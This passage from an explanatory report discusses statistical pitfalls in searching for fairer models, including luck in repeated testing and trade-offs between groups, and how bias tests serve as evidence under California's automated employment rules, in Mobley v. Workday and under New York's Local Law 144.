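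The fifth step matters because a long search will turn up some models that look fairer by luck. In the fraud example, the measured gap in false positive rates has a standard error of about 2.3 points. If the agency tried 100 models that all had a true gap of 20.8 points, and the measurement errors were independent, the best one would typically show a gap of about 15 points. The effect will be smaller in practice because the errors are usually related when every model is tested on the same people. Even so, only a test on fresh data can show how much of the improvement is real.

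Failing to find a better model doesn't prove that none exists, because the developer may have tried too few options or never questioned the outcome label. Small differences in performance are also hard to interpret. The nine extra fraudsters that the current model caught could easily be due to chance, so the agency and its critics could disagree about whether the second model performs as well. And a model that is fairer to one group may be worse for another. When Amsterdam corrected Smart Check for nationality, it increased a gap for parents.

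Organisations can use group labels to compare finished models without giving the labels to the models. This carries less legal risk than setting a different threshold for each group, but it still requires reliable labels. DWP could use its existing data to search for a model with smaller gaps by age and nationality, but it could not do this for race.

### Bias tests as evidence in US employment cases

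California's rules on automated employment decisions, in force since 1 October 2025, make bias testing relevant in court but do not require it. Someone who sues an employer can point to a lack of testing, and the employer can use its tests in its defence. Relevant factors include the quality, effectiveness, recency and scope of the testing, its results and what the employer did about them. Testing might therefore do less to help an employer that found a large gap between groups and ignored it. Employers must keep data from these systems for at least four years, so both sides may be able to recalculate the results.

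In *Mobley v. Workday*, job applicant Derek Mobley claims that Workday's screening software discriminates by race, age and disability. In July 2024, a federal court in California let the case continue on the theory that Workday acted as an agent of the employers that used its software. In May 2025, the court gave preliminary approval for the age claims to proceed as a nationwide collective action on behalf of applicants aged 40 and over. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates.

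An audit done for New York's Local Law 144 would be little help with these claims because the law doesn't require audits to cover age. Results pooled across all of Workday's customers could also hide gaps between age groups at some of them. But a collective action depends on a practice that affected applicants in a similar way, so gaps at a few employers might not be enough for the applicants' case. Both sides would need results by age for each employer and type of job, and a record of which software features each employer had switched on.
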